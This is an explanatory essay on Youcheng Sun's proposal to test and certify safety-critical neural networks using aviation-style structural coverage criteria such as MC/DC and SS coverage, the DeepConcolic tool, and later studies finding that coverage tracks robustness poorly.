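# Youcheng Sun's case for testing and certifying safety-critical machine learning with software-engineering methods

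## What does Sun argue, and why does he start from aircraft software?

Youcheng Sun is a computer scientist at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. He works on software testing and verification, including testing software that contains neural networks. Since 2018 he and various co-authors have argued that developers who put a neural network into a safety-critical system, such as a self-driving car, should test it against explicit, countable criteria, much as aircraft makers test flight software. They say the results should help a regulator decide whether to certify the system.

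Sun's comparison with aircraft comes from his own career. His MBZUAI staff profile, *Youcheng Sun*, lists a doctorate from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Italy, a postdoctoral position at Oxford, and faculty posts at Queen's University Belfast and the University of Manchester. His first papers, listed from 2013 in the CSAuthors bibliography *Youcheng Sun*, are mostly about real-time scheduling, the problem of showing that every task on a shared processor will meet its deadline. He later led source-code testing and verification for two British airborne software projects, SECT-AIR and AUTOSAC.

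Both projects aimed to cut the cost of aircraft software. In *SECT-AIR*, Paige, Zolotas and colleagues describe the project of that name, a £10.1 million programme coordinated by Rolls-Royce, with Oxford among the partners. It started in July 2016 and was planned to last three years. Safety-related code could cost more than $150 a line, and the amount of it in aircraft was doubling about every four years. Standards fix the quality of this code, so the savings had to come from automation.

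AUTOSAC (Automated Testing of SPARK Ada Contracts) addressed the time-consuming job of writing tests for individual functions. Sun, Brain and colleagues (2017), in *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*, give an average of two days per function. At that rate, a project of 250,000 lines, with 25 lines per function, needs 20,000 days of work. They give this as 50 person-years, which looks too low, since it is about 90 at 220 working days a year.

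### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the guidance that authorities use to approve airborne software. It sets objectives for each stage of development and describes the evidence needed to show that a developer has met them. Engineers first derive tests from the written requirements, without looking at the code, and check that the tests cover every requirement. They then run the tests and measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests exercised.

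Sun and colleagues explain that if some of the code never runs during testing, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody specified. Aviation engineers therefore use structural coverage to check the requirements and the tests written from them. An engineer who added tests just to raise coverage would lose that information.

A coverage criterion specifies what the tests must exercise. Statement coverage, a weak criterion, requires every statement to run at least once. Branch coverage requires the tests to take every branch. DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, for software at the highest criticality level. In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report a survey in which many developers thought this requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

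In MC/DC a decision is a true-or-false expression that the program acts on, and its conditions are the simplest true-or-false parts of that expression. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, use this decision as their example:

((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)

Four tests are enough to cover it.

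| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and their outcomes differ, so this condition alone can change the outcome. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 show it for c ≠ 4.

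Tests 1 and 2 are enough to make every condition, and the decision as a whole, come out both true and false. But if a programmer had forgotten b and c and written just a > 3, the code would give the right answer on tests 1, 2 and 3, and only test 4 would expose the mistake. Trying every combination would take eight tests here, and the number doubles with each added condition, whereas MC/DC can usually be met with one more test than there are conditions.

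In AUTOSAC, Sun's team applied MC/DC to the requirements instead of the code. An engineer writes each requirement as a contract, with a precondition that must hold before the function runs and a postcondition that must hold afterwards. The tool works out the MC/DC cases for the contract and splits them at the boundaries, so that M ≥ 0 becomes M = 0 and M > 0. For the requirement "M ≥ 0 and N ≤ 1000", this turns three MC/DC cases into eight. For each case, the tool asserts that the case can never arise and checks the assertion with CBMC, a bounded model checker that searches all executions up to a fixed length for a violation. The values in any violation it finds become the test for that case.

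The team tried this on two components of Rolls-Royce avionics code, a health monitor and a temperature sensor. The generated tests reached 100% statement coverage on ten subprograms and 68.75% on an eleventh, where Sun and colleagues had to refine the contracts and re-examine how the tool represented them. They went back to the requirements because coverage was low, which is how DO-178C intends coverage to be used. But statement coverage is a much weaker standard than MC/DC, and they do not report that the tests caught any faults.

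### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the preprint that became the 2019 paper, adapted MC/DC to neural networks. Three of the six authors worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the UK Ministry of Defence, and the ministry paid for part of the research.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, then adds up the results and a constant. In a ReLU network, the kind these papers mostly use, the neuron outputs this sum if it is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off for a given input, and the activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

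The 2019 paper contains a toy network with two inputs and three neurons in its first hidden layer. The input (0, 1) gives those neurons the sums 1, −2 and 1, so the first and third are on and the second is off. The input (0, −1) reverses the signs, giving −1, 2 and −1, so all three neurons flip.

The program that runs such a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions. It executes nearly the same statements for every input, so a single picture can bring statement coverage close to 100%. Retraining the network to sort tumours instead of traffic signs changes the weights but hardly any of the code, and code coverage does not measure weights. Sun and colleagues argue that a network's control flow is too simple to capture what the network has learned. They propose treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed it as its conditions, which leads to the criterion they call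 SS coverage.

### Adversarial examples as bugs

Any test needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether the software has passed. In AUTOSAC, the postcondition was the oracle. An image classifier should label every possible image correctly, but nobody can check that, because there are too many images and human labelling is expensive. Sun and colleagues therefore use an easier check. They start from an image that the network labels correctly, find a second image within a set distance of it, and compare the labels. The network passes if the labels agree; if they differ, the second image is an adversarial example. In one of their experiments, VGG16, a large image classifier, labelled a slightly altered photograph of a traffic light as "lipstick".

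In the introduction to their 2018 preprint, Sun and colleagues wrote that "Bugs here refer to adversarial examples," although their abstract called adversarial examples only a proxy for bugs. The 2019 paper also calls them a proxy, and it adds that test suites built around adversarial examples are not effective for assessing a network's functional properties.

"Proxy" is the better word, because this oracle tests robustness, the degree to which the output stays the same under small changes to the input. A network that has never learned to recognise cyclists at night may give the same wrong output before and after a small change to such an image. The oracle will not flag this error, because it starts only from images that the network gets right.

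### The argument in steps

Put together from the 2018 and 2019 papers, the argument runs like this:

1. Safety-critical software needs evidence that its makers have tested it adequately.
2. A neural network in a safety-critical system is software, so it needs such evidence too.
3. Existing measures of adequate testing do not fit neural networks.
4. Testers therefore need measures adapted to the way networks work.
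5. Results on those measures can support a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Sun and his co-authors argue for only some of this. They base the need for evidence on industrial practice, with aviation as the model. They call it "arguable" how far coverage ensures correct behaviour, and claim only that high coverage can raise users' confidence.

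A neural network is software, but that fact supports less of the argument than it seems to. Flight software has low-level requirements for each function, and these give structural coverage its meaning. Nobody writes a requirement for a single neuron. Low coverage in a network can therefore show only that the tests left some of its internal behaviour untried, whereas under DO-178C it can also reveal a missing requirement or stray code. So the papers borrow the measure without the process around it. The 2019 paper's closest substitute is an experiment that treats each label, such as the digit 7, as a function for the tests to cover.

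The authors argue convincingly that existing measures do not fit. Besides the point about control flow, they examine measures that other researchers had designed for networks. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test switches on, is too easy to satisfy, since a few images from the training set can reach 100%. Another proposal requires a test for every activation pattern, but the number of possible patterns can double with each added neuron, so no tester could finish. There is clearly room for a measure between these two.

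The replacement need not be another structural measure. A tester could instead cover driving situations, such as rain, darkness or a child at the kerb, and the 2019 paper cites work of that kind. A developer could also try to prove the important properties outright. The case for the adapted criteria that Sun and his co-authors chose therefore depends heavily on their experiments, which are meant to show that the criteria are hard to satisfy by accident, practical to compute, and good at finding adversarial examples.

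Sun and colleagues discuss safety cases in only one sentence, in the conclusion of their 2019 paper. They write that the coverage results provide evidence of adversarial robustness, which is "envisaged to contribute to safety cases", but they do not build a safety case. In aviation, as Paige and colleagues describe it, the developer has to convince a certifying authority that the system is acceptably safe in its environment, and test data is one part of the evidence. Sun and colleagues do not explain how a network's coverage percentage would enter such an argument or how much weight it should carry, so their claim is a reasonable hope at this point.

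### Sun's work since 2024

Sun presents software testing as one of three complementary kinds of method, alongside formal verification and explainable AI. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Explainable AI covers methods for showing why a model gave a particular output. He described this approach in a March 2024 talk, given while he was still at Manchester, whose abstract appears in MBZUAI's *Trustworthiness Assurance for Autonomous Software Systems in the AI Era* (2024). He cites accidents involving autonomous systems, some of them fatal, as motivation. He means the methods for systems across a broad range of criticality, though the abstract doesn't explain how to choose the mix for a given level of risk. By the time of the talk, his funders included Google, BAE Systems and the Ethereum Foundation as well as Dstl.

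Much of his newest work applies large language models to ordinary code. His 2025 papers include ReqInOne, a language-model agent that writes software requirements specifications, and two on using language models to guide fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use CBMC again, in work partly funded by Amazon. Language-model agents draft the contracts, which engineers wrote by hand in AUTOSAC, and the model checker checks each function against its draft contract.

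By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had merged 14 of the 42 fixes that the team had proposed from the tool's findings, and the team had confirmed another 68 defects in eleven other projects. A finding of no defects holds only within the checker's bounds and under the drafted contract. The agents draft each contract from the code and the places that call it, whereas DO-178C starts with independent requirements. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a contract drawn from a function's body alone can encode a bug as intended behaviour, and they have the agents prioritise conditions that the calling code supports.

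## How can coverage be measured and raised in a neural network?

To measure coverage, a tester needs a list of items to test and a rule for when each one counts as covered. Sun and colleagues build their list from pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Each pair consists of a condition neuron and a decision neuron that receives its output.

### SS coverage and its three variants

Two tests cover such a pair under SS coverage (short for sign-sign) if:

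- the condition neuron flips, so that it is on for one test and off for the other;
- no other neuron in its layer flips;
- the decision neuron flips.

The "sign" is that of the neuron's sum, and a sum of zero counts as on.

A neuron's value can also change a lot without a flip, so Sun and colleagues add three criteria that replace one or both flips with a large change in value. The developer supplies a value function that defines "large", for example as at least a doubling of the sum.

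| Criterion | Condition neuron | Rest of its layer | Decision neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SS (sign-sign) | flips | no flips | flips |
| VS (value-sign) | large change, no flip | no flips | flips |
| SV (sign-value) | flips | no flips | large change, no flip |
| VV (value-value) | large change, no flip | no flips | large change, no flip |

For a given pair of neurons, the same two tests can satisfy at most one row of this table, so the criteria complement each other. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's sum to at least double for SV coverage and to grow at least fivefold for VV coverage, thresholds they admit are empirical. They set no minimum change for the condition neuron in VV coverage. Without one, two tests that cover a decision neuron paired with one condition neuron also cover it paired with every other condition neuron, so VV coverage no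 longer measures individual pairs.

The formula is the same for all four criteria:

coverage = neuron pairs that the tests cover ÷ all neuron pairs

The two tests can be any pair in the suite, even if they don't resemble each other. Measuring coverage therefore takes a lot of computation, because a test set of 10,000 images contains nearly 50 million pairs. For this reason, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) includes SS coverage only in a small side experiment. For large networks, Sun and colleagues treat a set of neurons as a single neuron, which flips only if every neuron in the set flips.

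### A worked example

The toy network described earlier also has a second hidden layer of three neurons. Sun and colleagues number the input layer as layer 1, so n2,1 is the first neuron of the first hidden layer and n3,1 is the first neuron of the next. They compare the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), which give these sums:

| Neuron | Input (0.1, 0) | Input (0, −1) | Flips? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
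| n2,1 | 0.4 | −1 | yes |
| n2,2 | 0 | 2 | no |
| n2,3 | −0.1 | −1 | no |
| n3,1 | 0.8 | −14 | yes |
| n3,2 | 1.2 | 12 | no |
| n3,3 | −0.4 | 8 | yes |

Only n2,1 flips in the first hidden layer, and n3,1 flips in the next, so the two tests cover the pair (n2,1, n3,1). They also cover (n2,1, n3,3). Sun and colleagues say SS coverage is evidence that the condition neuron's flip "independently affects" the decision neuron.

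The arithmetic doesn't support that here. The sum for n3,1 is

n3,1 = 2 × n2,1 − 7 × n2,2 + n2,3

where a neuron that is off contributes 0. For the first input this is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. For the second it is −7 × 2 = −14, and all of that comes from n2,2, which rose from 0 to 2 without flipping. When n2,1 turns off, it only takes away its own 0.8. If n2,2 had stayed at 0, the sum would have been 0, which counts as on, and n3,1 would not have flipped at all.

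The neuron n3,1 can also flip without n2,1 flipping. Changing the input from (0.1, 0) to (0.35, −1) leaves n2,1 at 0.4 and raises n2,2 to 2. This brings n3,1 to −13.2, flipping it without flipping any neuron in the first hidden layer.

In MC/DC a condition is either true or false, so when the other conditions are held fixed, only the one that changed can have affected the outcome. SS coverage fixes the signs of the other neurons but lets their values move, so "independent effect" is a weaker claim than in MC/DC. A pair of tests on this network can still provide the stronger evidence. The inputs (0.12, −0.05) and (0, −0.05) keep n2,2 at 0.1 and n2,3 off, while n2,1 goes from 0.43 to off and n3,1 drops from 0.16 to −0.7, so n2,1 causes the sign change. But SS coverage counts both pairs of tests equally, and a coverage percentage doesn't show how many of the covered pairs provide only the weaker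 evidence.

Some later criteria measure influence more directly. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes a 2021 criterion called contribution coverage, which multiplies a neuron's output by the weight of its connection to the next layer. In the toy network, that product is −14 for n2,2 and 0 for n2,1.

### Between neuron coverage and every activation pattern

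For the same two inputs, SS coverage falls between neuron coverage and coverage of activation patterns. Together the inputs switch on five of the six hidden neurons, so neuron coverage is 83%. They cover two of the nine pairs of hidden neurons, so SS coverage is 22%. They exercise two activation patterns, out of as many as 64 for six neurons.

Sun and colleagues also prove that some coverage criteria are weaker than others. They call one criterion weaker than another if any test suite that reaches 100% on the stronger one must also reach 100% on the weaker one. Neuron coverage is weaker than SS coverage, because a neuron that flips between two tests must be on for one of them. SS coverage is weaker than coverage of every activation pattern, because a suite with a test for each pattern would cover every pair that tests can cover.

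How much the criteria differ in practice depends on the network. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran standard test sets through five networks. Three are LeNets, which read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. ResNet20 classifies the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway's centre line. For the four pair criteria, they counted pairs of feature maps (groups of neurons) instead of pairs of single neurons.

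| Network | Neuron coverage | SS | VS | SV | VV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-1 | 100% | 5.77% | 23.08% | 63.46% | 100% |
| LeNet-4 | 90.58% | 44.17% | 58.20% | 35.68% | 67.21% |
| LeNet-5 | 96.12% | 10.62% | 13.71% | 8.40% | 15.23% |
| ResNet20 | 100% | 24.66% | 52.20% | 51.58% | 99.63% |
| TinyTaxiNet | 67.65% | 27.60% | 41.67% | 28.65% | 46.88% |

SS coverage is well below neuron coverage in every case, which leaves room for a better test suite to score higher. VV coverage ranges from 15% to 100%, and a given score is hard to interpret without knowing the network.

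High neuron coverage isn't always easy to reach either. In the table, a neuron counts as on if its output is above 0, but a tester can set a higher threshold. For ResNet20, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts neuron coverage from 99.16% to 13.99%. A percentage from any of these criteria is hard to interpret without knowing the settings used.

### How DeepConcolic generates tests

Since ordinary test sets leave most SS pairs uncovered, a tester who wants higher coverage has to make new inputs. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced a tool for this, DeepConcolic, in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*. "Concolic" joins "concrete" and "symbolic". Software testers already used concolic testing on ordinary programs, where a tool runs the program on a concrete input, picks a path the run did not take, and solves constraints to find an input that will take it. In a neural network,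 an activation pattern takes the place of the path.

For SS coverage, DeepConcolic works like this:

1. It picks a pair that the suite does not yet cover, and the existing test that comes nearest to covering it. "Nearest" means that the condition neuron's sum is closest to zero, after a correction for the different scales of the layers.
2. It writes down the activation pattern it wants. The condition and decision neurons flip. The other neurons in the condition's layer, and all neurons in earlier layers, stay as they are for the existing test.
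3. It solves for the input that has this pattern and differs least from the existing test.
4. It checks that the new input is valid, meaning within a set distance of an input with a known label. A valid input joins the suite. Otherwise the tool tries again, until it exceeds its budget and records the requirement as failed.
5. Once it has met or given up on every requirement, it applies the test oracle to the suite.

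Step 3 is a linear program, meaning that the constraints and the quantity to minimise are all linear. A ReLU network as a whole is not linear, because its neurons switch on and off, but once the tool has fixed which neurons are on, each neuron's sum is a linear function of the input. Each neuron then adds the constraint that its sum must be at least 0 if it is on and negative if it is off.

The toy network is small enough to solve by hand. Starting from (0.1, 0), the tool would look for an input that turns off n2,1 and n3,1 and leaves n2,2 on and n2,3 off. The sum for n2,1 is four times the first input plus the second, so it starts at 0.4. If both inputs fall by the same amount d, the sum becomes 0.4 − 5d, and n2,1 turns off once d exceeds 0.08. The solution is just past (0.02, −0.08), which is much closer to the starting point than (0, −1) is.

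DeepConcolic can measure distance as the largest change to any one pixel, written L∞, or as the number of pixels changed, written L0. Only L∞ can be encoded in a linear program. For L0 the tool uses a slower global search, which required too much computation for SS coverage.

The oracle uses the same distance to find the correctly labelled input nearest to the new test, then compares their labels. Sun and colleagues set the limits at 0.3 for L∞, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and at 100 pixels for L0. A change of 0.3 to every pixel is not small, so a failure near that limit is weaker evidence of a fault than one that needs a change of only one grey level.

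A distance limit also works better for some kinds of data than for others. An image with a few altered pixels is still an image, but changing some of the 561 measurements that summarise a phone's motion-sensor readings may produce a combination that no phone could record. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of DeepConcolic with optional filters that reject such inputs.

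### When the linear program finds nothing

Sun and colleagues' 2019 claim that the linear-programming method returns a pair of inputs "as long as one exists" is true only for the activation pattern that the tool fixed in step 2. Each attempt tries one pattern, though many might cover the same pair of neurons.

This happens in the toy network. Suppose the tool is trying to cover (n2,1, n3,1) and starts from the input (0, 1), for which n2,1, n2,3 and n3,1 are on and n2,2 is off. The target pattern switches n2,1 and n3,1 off and leaves the other two unchanged. But with n2,1 and n2,2 both off, the sum for n3,1 equals the output of n2,3, which can't be negative. The linear program therefore has no solution, even though the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) cover the pair.

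A failed solve doesn't prove that no test can cover the pair. Trying other starting tests helps, but trying every pattern would bring back the problem that SS coverage was meant to avoid. In general, deciding whether any test suite can meet a requirement is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If DeepConcolic stops at 87%, the tester can't tell whether the missing 13% is impossible to cover or the tool just failed to find the tests. Unreachable branches cause the same difficulty in ordinary code, but an engineer can read the branch and often work out why no test reaches it.

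### Larger networks and gradient search

On three small networks, with 182 to 378 hidden neurons, solving one linear program took between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds on a laptop. But the largest network has 22,852 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers, so trying each pair once would take about four and a half hours. To save time, Sun and colleagues suggest testing only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision neuron.

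That doesn't help enough with millions of neurons. Linear programming also fails for networks that use smooth functions such as tanh or the sigmoid instead of ReLU. Their neurons don't switch between two straight-line behaviours, so fixing an on/off pattern doesn't make the network linear.

For these cases, Sun and colleagues use gradient search. The gradient gives the direction in which changing the input most changes the network's output. The search takes an image from the dataset and makes an altered copy. If the two images cover the target pair, it stops. If too many other neurons have flipped, it moves the copy back towards the original. Otherwise, it moves the copy further away. It repeats this for a limited number of steps. The search scales well, but it can miss solutions that the gradient doesn't lead to.

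It also makes the results harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues create the altered copy with the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a standard way of producing adversarial examples. If the finished suite contains many adversarial examples, some may be due to that starting point rather than to the coverage criterion.

### What DeepConcolic achieved in 2018

Sun, Wu and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore, the 2017 tool that introduced neuron coverage. Both tools started from a single random image. On MNIST, DeepConcolic reached 97.60% neuron coverage with the L∞ distance, while DeepXplore's three modes reached 80.77% to 82.68%. On CIFAR-10, DeepConcolic reached 84.98% with L∞, less than two points above DeepXplore's best mode, but 98.63% with the L0 distance.

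DeepXplore finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a time limit of twelve hours. The comparison therefore shows that a slower, more methodical search can cover neurons that DeepXplore misses, but not which tool would do better in the same amount of time.

They also tested how sharply a network's output can change. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that produced it, and a large value suggests that small alterations can mislead the network. Around one MNIST image, the highest ratio among a million random pairs of inputs was 3.23, while DeepConcolic found a pair with a ratio of 10.38. DeepConcolic also found higher ratios than random sampling across 50 images from each dataset. But it found these pairs with a separate search that directly increases the ratio, so the result is not evidence about SS coverage.

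The figures for SS coverage itself were poor. These are the shares of tests that were adversarial examples under the L∞ distance:

| Criterion guiding the tests | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% |
| SS coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% |

Neuron boundary coverage requires tests that push a neuron's value outside its usual range. On MNIST, SS coverage produced one adversarial example per 5,000 tests, and the rate for the much easier criterion was about 700 times as high. The ratio isn't a fair measure of the two criteria because the set-ups differed: the SS runs began with 1,000 images and tested only a subset of the neurons. Still, a stricter criterion did not lead to more failures here. SS coverage had the lowest share of adversarial examples on both datasets, while neuron coverage and neuron boundary coverage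 each had the highest share on one.

Researchers have since applied concolic testing to newer kinds of network, with less reliance on coverage. In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to change a classifier's label by altering one pixel. They tested three small Transformers and two older image networks, with 900 seconds per attempt. Their tool succeeded in 60% of 500 attempts, against 15% for a search without access to the network's internals. They argue that coverage need not track the behaviour that changes a label, so the tool chooses which constraint to solve next by estimating how much the neurons involved influence the current prediction. On their main two-layer Transformer, choosing constraints this way raised success only from 56% to 60%, but it halved the median time to find a failure.

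## Does high coverage show that a network is safe?

High coverage alone doesn't show that a network is safe, and Sun and colleagues never quite claimed that it did. When they offered coverage results as evidence of adversarial robustness in 2019, they regarded a network as robust if its test suite had high coverage and only a small share of the tests turned out to be adversarial.

Finding no faults in a network is reassuring only if the search was thorough, and coverage is the proposed measure of thoroughness. The argument therefore works only if test suites with higher coverage are more likely to expose a network's faults.

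### The 2019 experiments

Sun and colleagues trained ten small networks on MNIST, each at least 97% accurate, and generated tests for them by linear programming. The tests reached high SS coverage, from 86.7% to 100%, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial. That share is far higher than the 0.02% in the 2018 experiment, which targeted only a subset of the neurons.

But the coverage figures don't distinguish the robust networks from the fragile ones. Two of the ten networks had almost identical SS coverage, 99.7% and 99.8%, yet 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial for one and 8.4% for the other.

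Higher coverage also didn't indicate a safer network when Sun and colleagues compared two convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. The complex one had 14,208 hidden neurons and the simple one 1,536. For one pair of feature maps, 1.6% of the tests were adversarial on the complex network and 7.6% on the simple one, so the simple network was easier to fool. Yet its SS coverage was slightly higher, at 100% against 99.7%. The simple network was also easier to fool with an ordinary attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM). Sun and colleagues reasonably take this as confirmation, but it also means that a tester could have found the weaker network without measuring coverage.

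They also plot how far the adversarial examples lie from the original images. A network that fails only after large changes is presumably more robust. The paper says the opposite, that most of a robust network's adversarial examples should lie at a small distance, because this means "more effort" to fool it. That looks like a mistake, and anyone using such a plot in a safety case would have to settle which reading is right.

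Sun and colleagues state some of the limits themselves. A test suite normally pairs each input with the output it should produce, but their coverage formula uses only the inputs. A suite can therefore score 100% even if the network gets every answer wrong. The results are also limited because the thresholds are empirical and the oracle checks only robustness.

The experiments also lack a control. Showing that coverage helps would require comparing these suites with equally large ones made by the same kind of search without a coverage target. On CIFAR-10, for example, gradient search reached more than 90% SS coverage, and on average 84.36% of the tests were adversarial. But that search starts from FGSM, a method for generating adversarial examples, so we can't tell from this figure what the coverage target added.

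### What found the failures?

Li, Ma and colleagues raised this problem almost immediately, on 31 May 2019, in the same software engineering conference session where Sun's team demonstrated DeepConcolic. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), they argued that coverage-guided testing finds adversarial examples because it searches for them, rather than because it achieves high coverage. Coverage criteria divide a network's possible behaviour into many small regions. In a preliminary study, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these regions, while natural images were sparse. A search for adversarial examples will therefore find them almost anywhere, whatever its coverage.

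According to Guo and colleagues, when the same team tested natural inputs instead of adversarial examples, it found no significant correlation between coverage and the misclassification rate. That test used criteria based on neuron outputs, which Guo and colleagues class separately from Sun's criteria.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, studied the effects of deliberately raising neuron coverage, the only coverage measure they tested. They modified two standard attacks by adding a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly across the neurons, then generated 2,095 suites of 100 images for eight networks, two of which steer cars. They measured coverage at four thresholds, giving 64 possible correlations between neuron coverage and the attack's success rate, one for each combination of network, attack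 and threshold. Only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative.

The attacks succeeded 65% of the time on average without the extra term, and 35% at its highest setting. Part of this drop is unsurprising, since an attack optimised for two goals will usually do worse at the first, but anyone who generates tests to raise coverage faces the same trade-off. The images also tended to become less natural, and the extra term pushed the networks' predictions towards particular labels. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective, though they don't call it useless, and aviation follows much the same rule.

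Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on each method's adversarial examples, which gave 100 networks in all. They then calculated 25 metrics, eight of which measured coverage: neuron coverage, five refinements of it, and two versions of surprise adequacy, which measures how much a test differs from the training data. They mentioned Sun's criteria but did not test them. The whole experiment took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

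They measured robustness with the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score, an estimate of the smallest change to an input that could alter the network's label. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with CLEVER, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Only one of the other coverage metrics correlated positively with robustness, and that correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

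In this first comparison, Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test set on every network to see whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. That doesn't quite test Sun's argument, which is about whether a suite with higher coverage tests a given network better. The second comparison comes closer. Dong and colleagues checked whether the networks whose coverage rose most after adding adversarial tests also gained most from retraining, and found no positive correlation for any coverage metric.

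Dong and colleagues suggest that the criteria they tested may be too weak to distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. That objection might not apply to SS coverage, which is stricter. Li's objection still applies, because a stricter criterion only divides the network's behaviour more finely, and adversarial examples may still be everywhere.

Later work on coverage gives a more mixed picture. Yan and colleagues (2020) found that structural and non-structural coverage complement each other. According to Guo and colleagues' summary of the results, neuron coverage rose with the number of different labels in a suite but did not track errors, while surprise coverage did roughly the reverse. Guo and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies and concluded that higher structural coverage does not necessarily improve error detection. They recommend designing criteria around the property a tester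 cares about, such as robustness or fairness.

Newer criteria have problems too. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) criticises NeuraL Coverage, a 2023 criterion with strong experimental results, because adding a test can lower coverage and reordering the tests can change it. Sun's formula has neither flaw, because a pair of neurons stays covered once any two tests in the suite cover it.

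### RobOT drops coverage as the guide

Sun wrote *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) with two of the critics, Jingyi Wang and Jun Sun, who had both worked on the 100-network study. *RobOT* accepts that neuron coverage does not track robustness, and includes DeepConcolic among the tools whose usefulness for improving robustness nobody had rigorously evaluated.

Wang and colleagues also point out that testing a network differs from testing a program. When a test exposes a bug in ordinary software, a programmer patches it, and the program is better as long as the patch breaks nothing else. A developer usually repairs a network by retraining it with the failed tests, which changes weights throughout the network and may not fix the fault. They conclude that a test's value depends on what happens after retraining.

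RobOT, short for robustness-oriented testing, works as a loop:

1. The user sets a robustness requirement, meaning the accuracy that the network must reach on adversarial examples from a given attack.
2. The tool generates tests and adds them to the training data.
3. It retrains the network and measures its robustness on a separate set of adversarial examples.
4. It repeats this until the network meets the requirement or the testing budget runs out.

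To choose tests, RobOT uses the loss, the number that training tries to minimise and that is high when the network is badly wrong. A test with a higher loss should teach the network more. But some images produce high losses more easily than others, so Wang and colleagues ask how close each test comes to the worst loss in its own neighbourhood. When the neighbourhood is a ball around the original image, their measure is

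first-order loss = radius of the ball × size of the gradient at the test

If the gradient is zero, no small step in any direction raises the loss much, and Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the loss has peaked. The gradient is also zero where the loss is flat and low, so the formula alone can't identify a strong test. RobOT's generator keeps only inputs that change the network's label, and it is designed to mix tests with low and high values.

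Wang and colleagues compared this generator with ADAPT, a tool guided by neuron coverage, on four datasets. They ran each tool for 20 minutes, retrained the networks on the inputs it generated, and measured the gain in accuracy on adversarial examples.

| Dataset | RobOT tests | Gain | ADAPT tests | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 7,226 | 68.02% | 8,943 | 54.38% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 18,527 | 69.03% | 21,872 | 27.24% |
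| SVHN (house numbers) | 24,864 | 39.99% | 33,692 | 34.51% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 4,050 | 27.36% | 6,947 | 20.54% |

RobOT did better in every case with fewer tests, though its margin on SVHN was modest. The coverage-guided tests also helped. In a separate experiment on choosing tests from a large pool, RobOT's method improved robustness about 50% more on average than DeepGini, which picks the inputs the network is least certain about. Retraining on the selected attack examples lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points.

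The main weakness is how Wang and colleagues measured robustness. They used two attacks, FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that takes several small steps. In part of the selection experiment, they also used those attacks, with the same settings, to make the retraining tests. When they tried the retrained networks on examples from three coverage-guided tools, robustness fell noticeably. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only 14% to 19% of those examples correctly, averaged over the selection methods. So the coverage-guided tools were finding failures that retraining on the attacks had not fixed. I think this is a reason to keep such tools as one source of varied tests, even if their coverage percentage is a poor measure of robustness.

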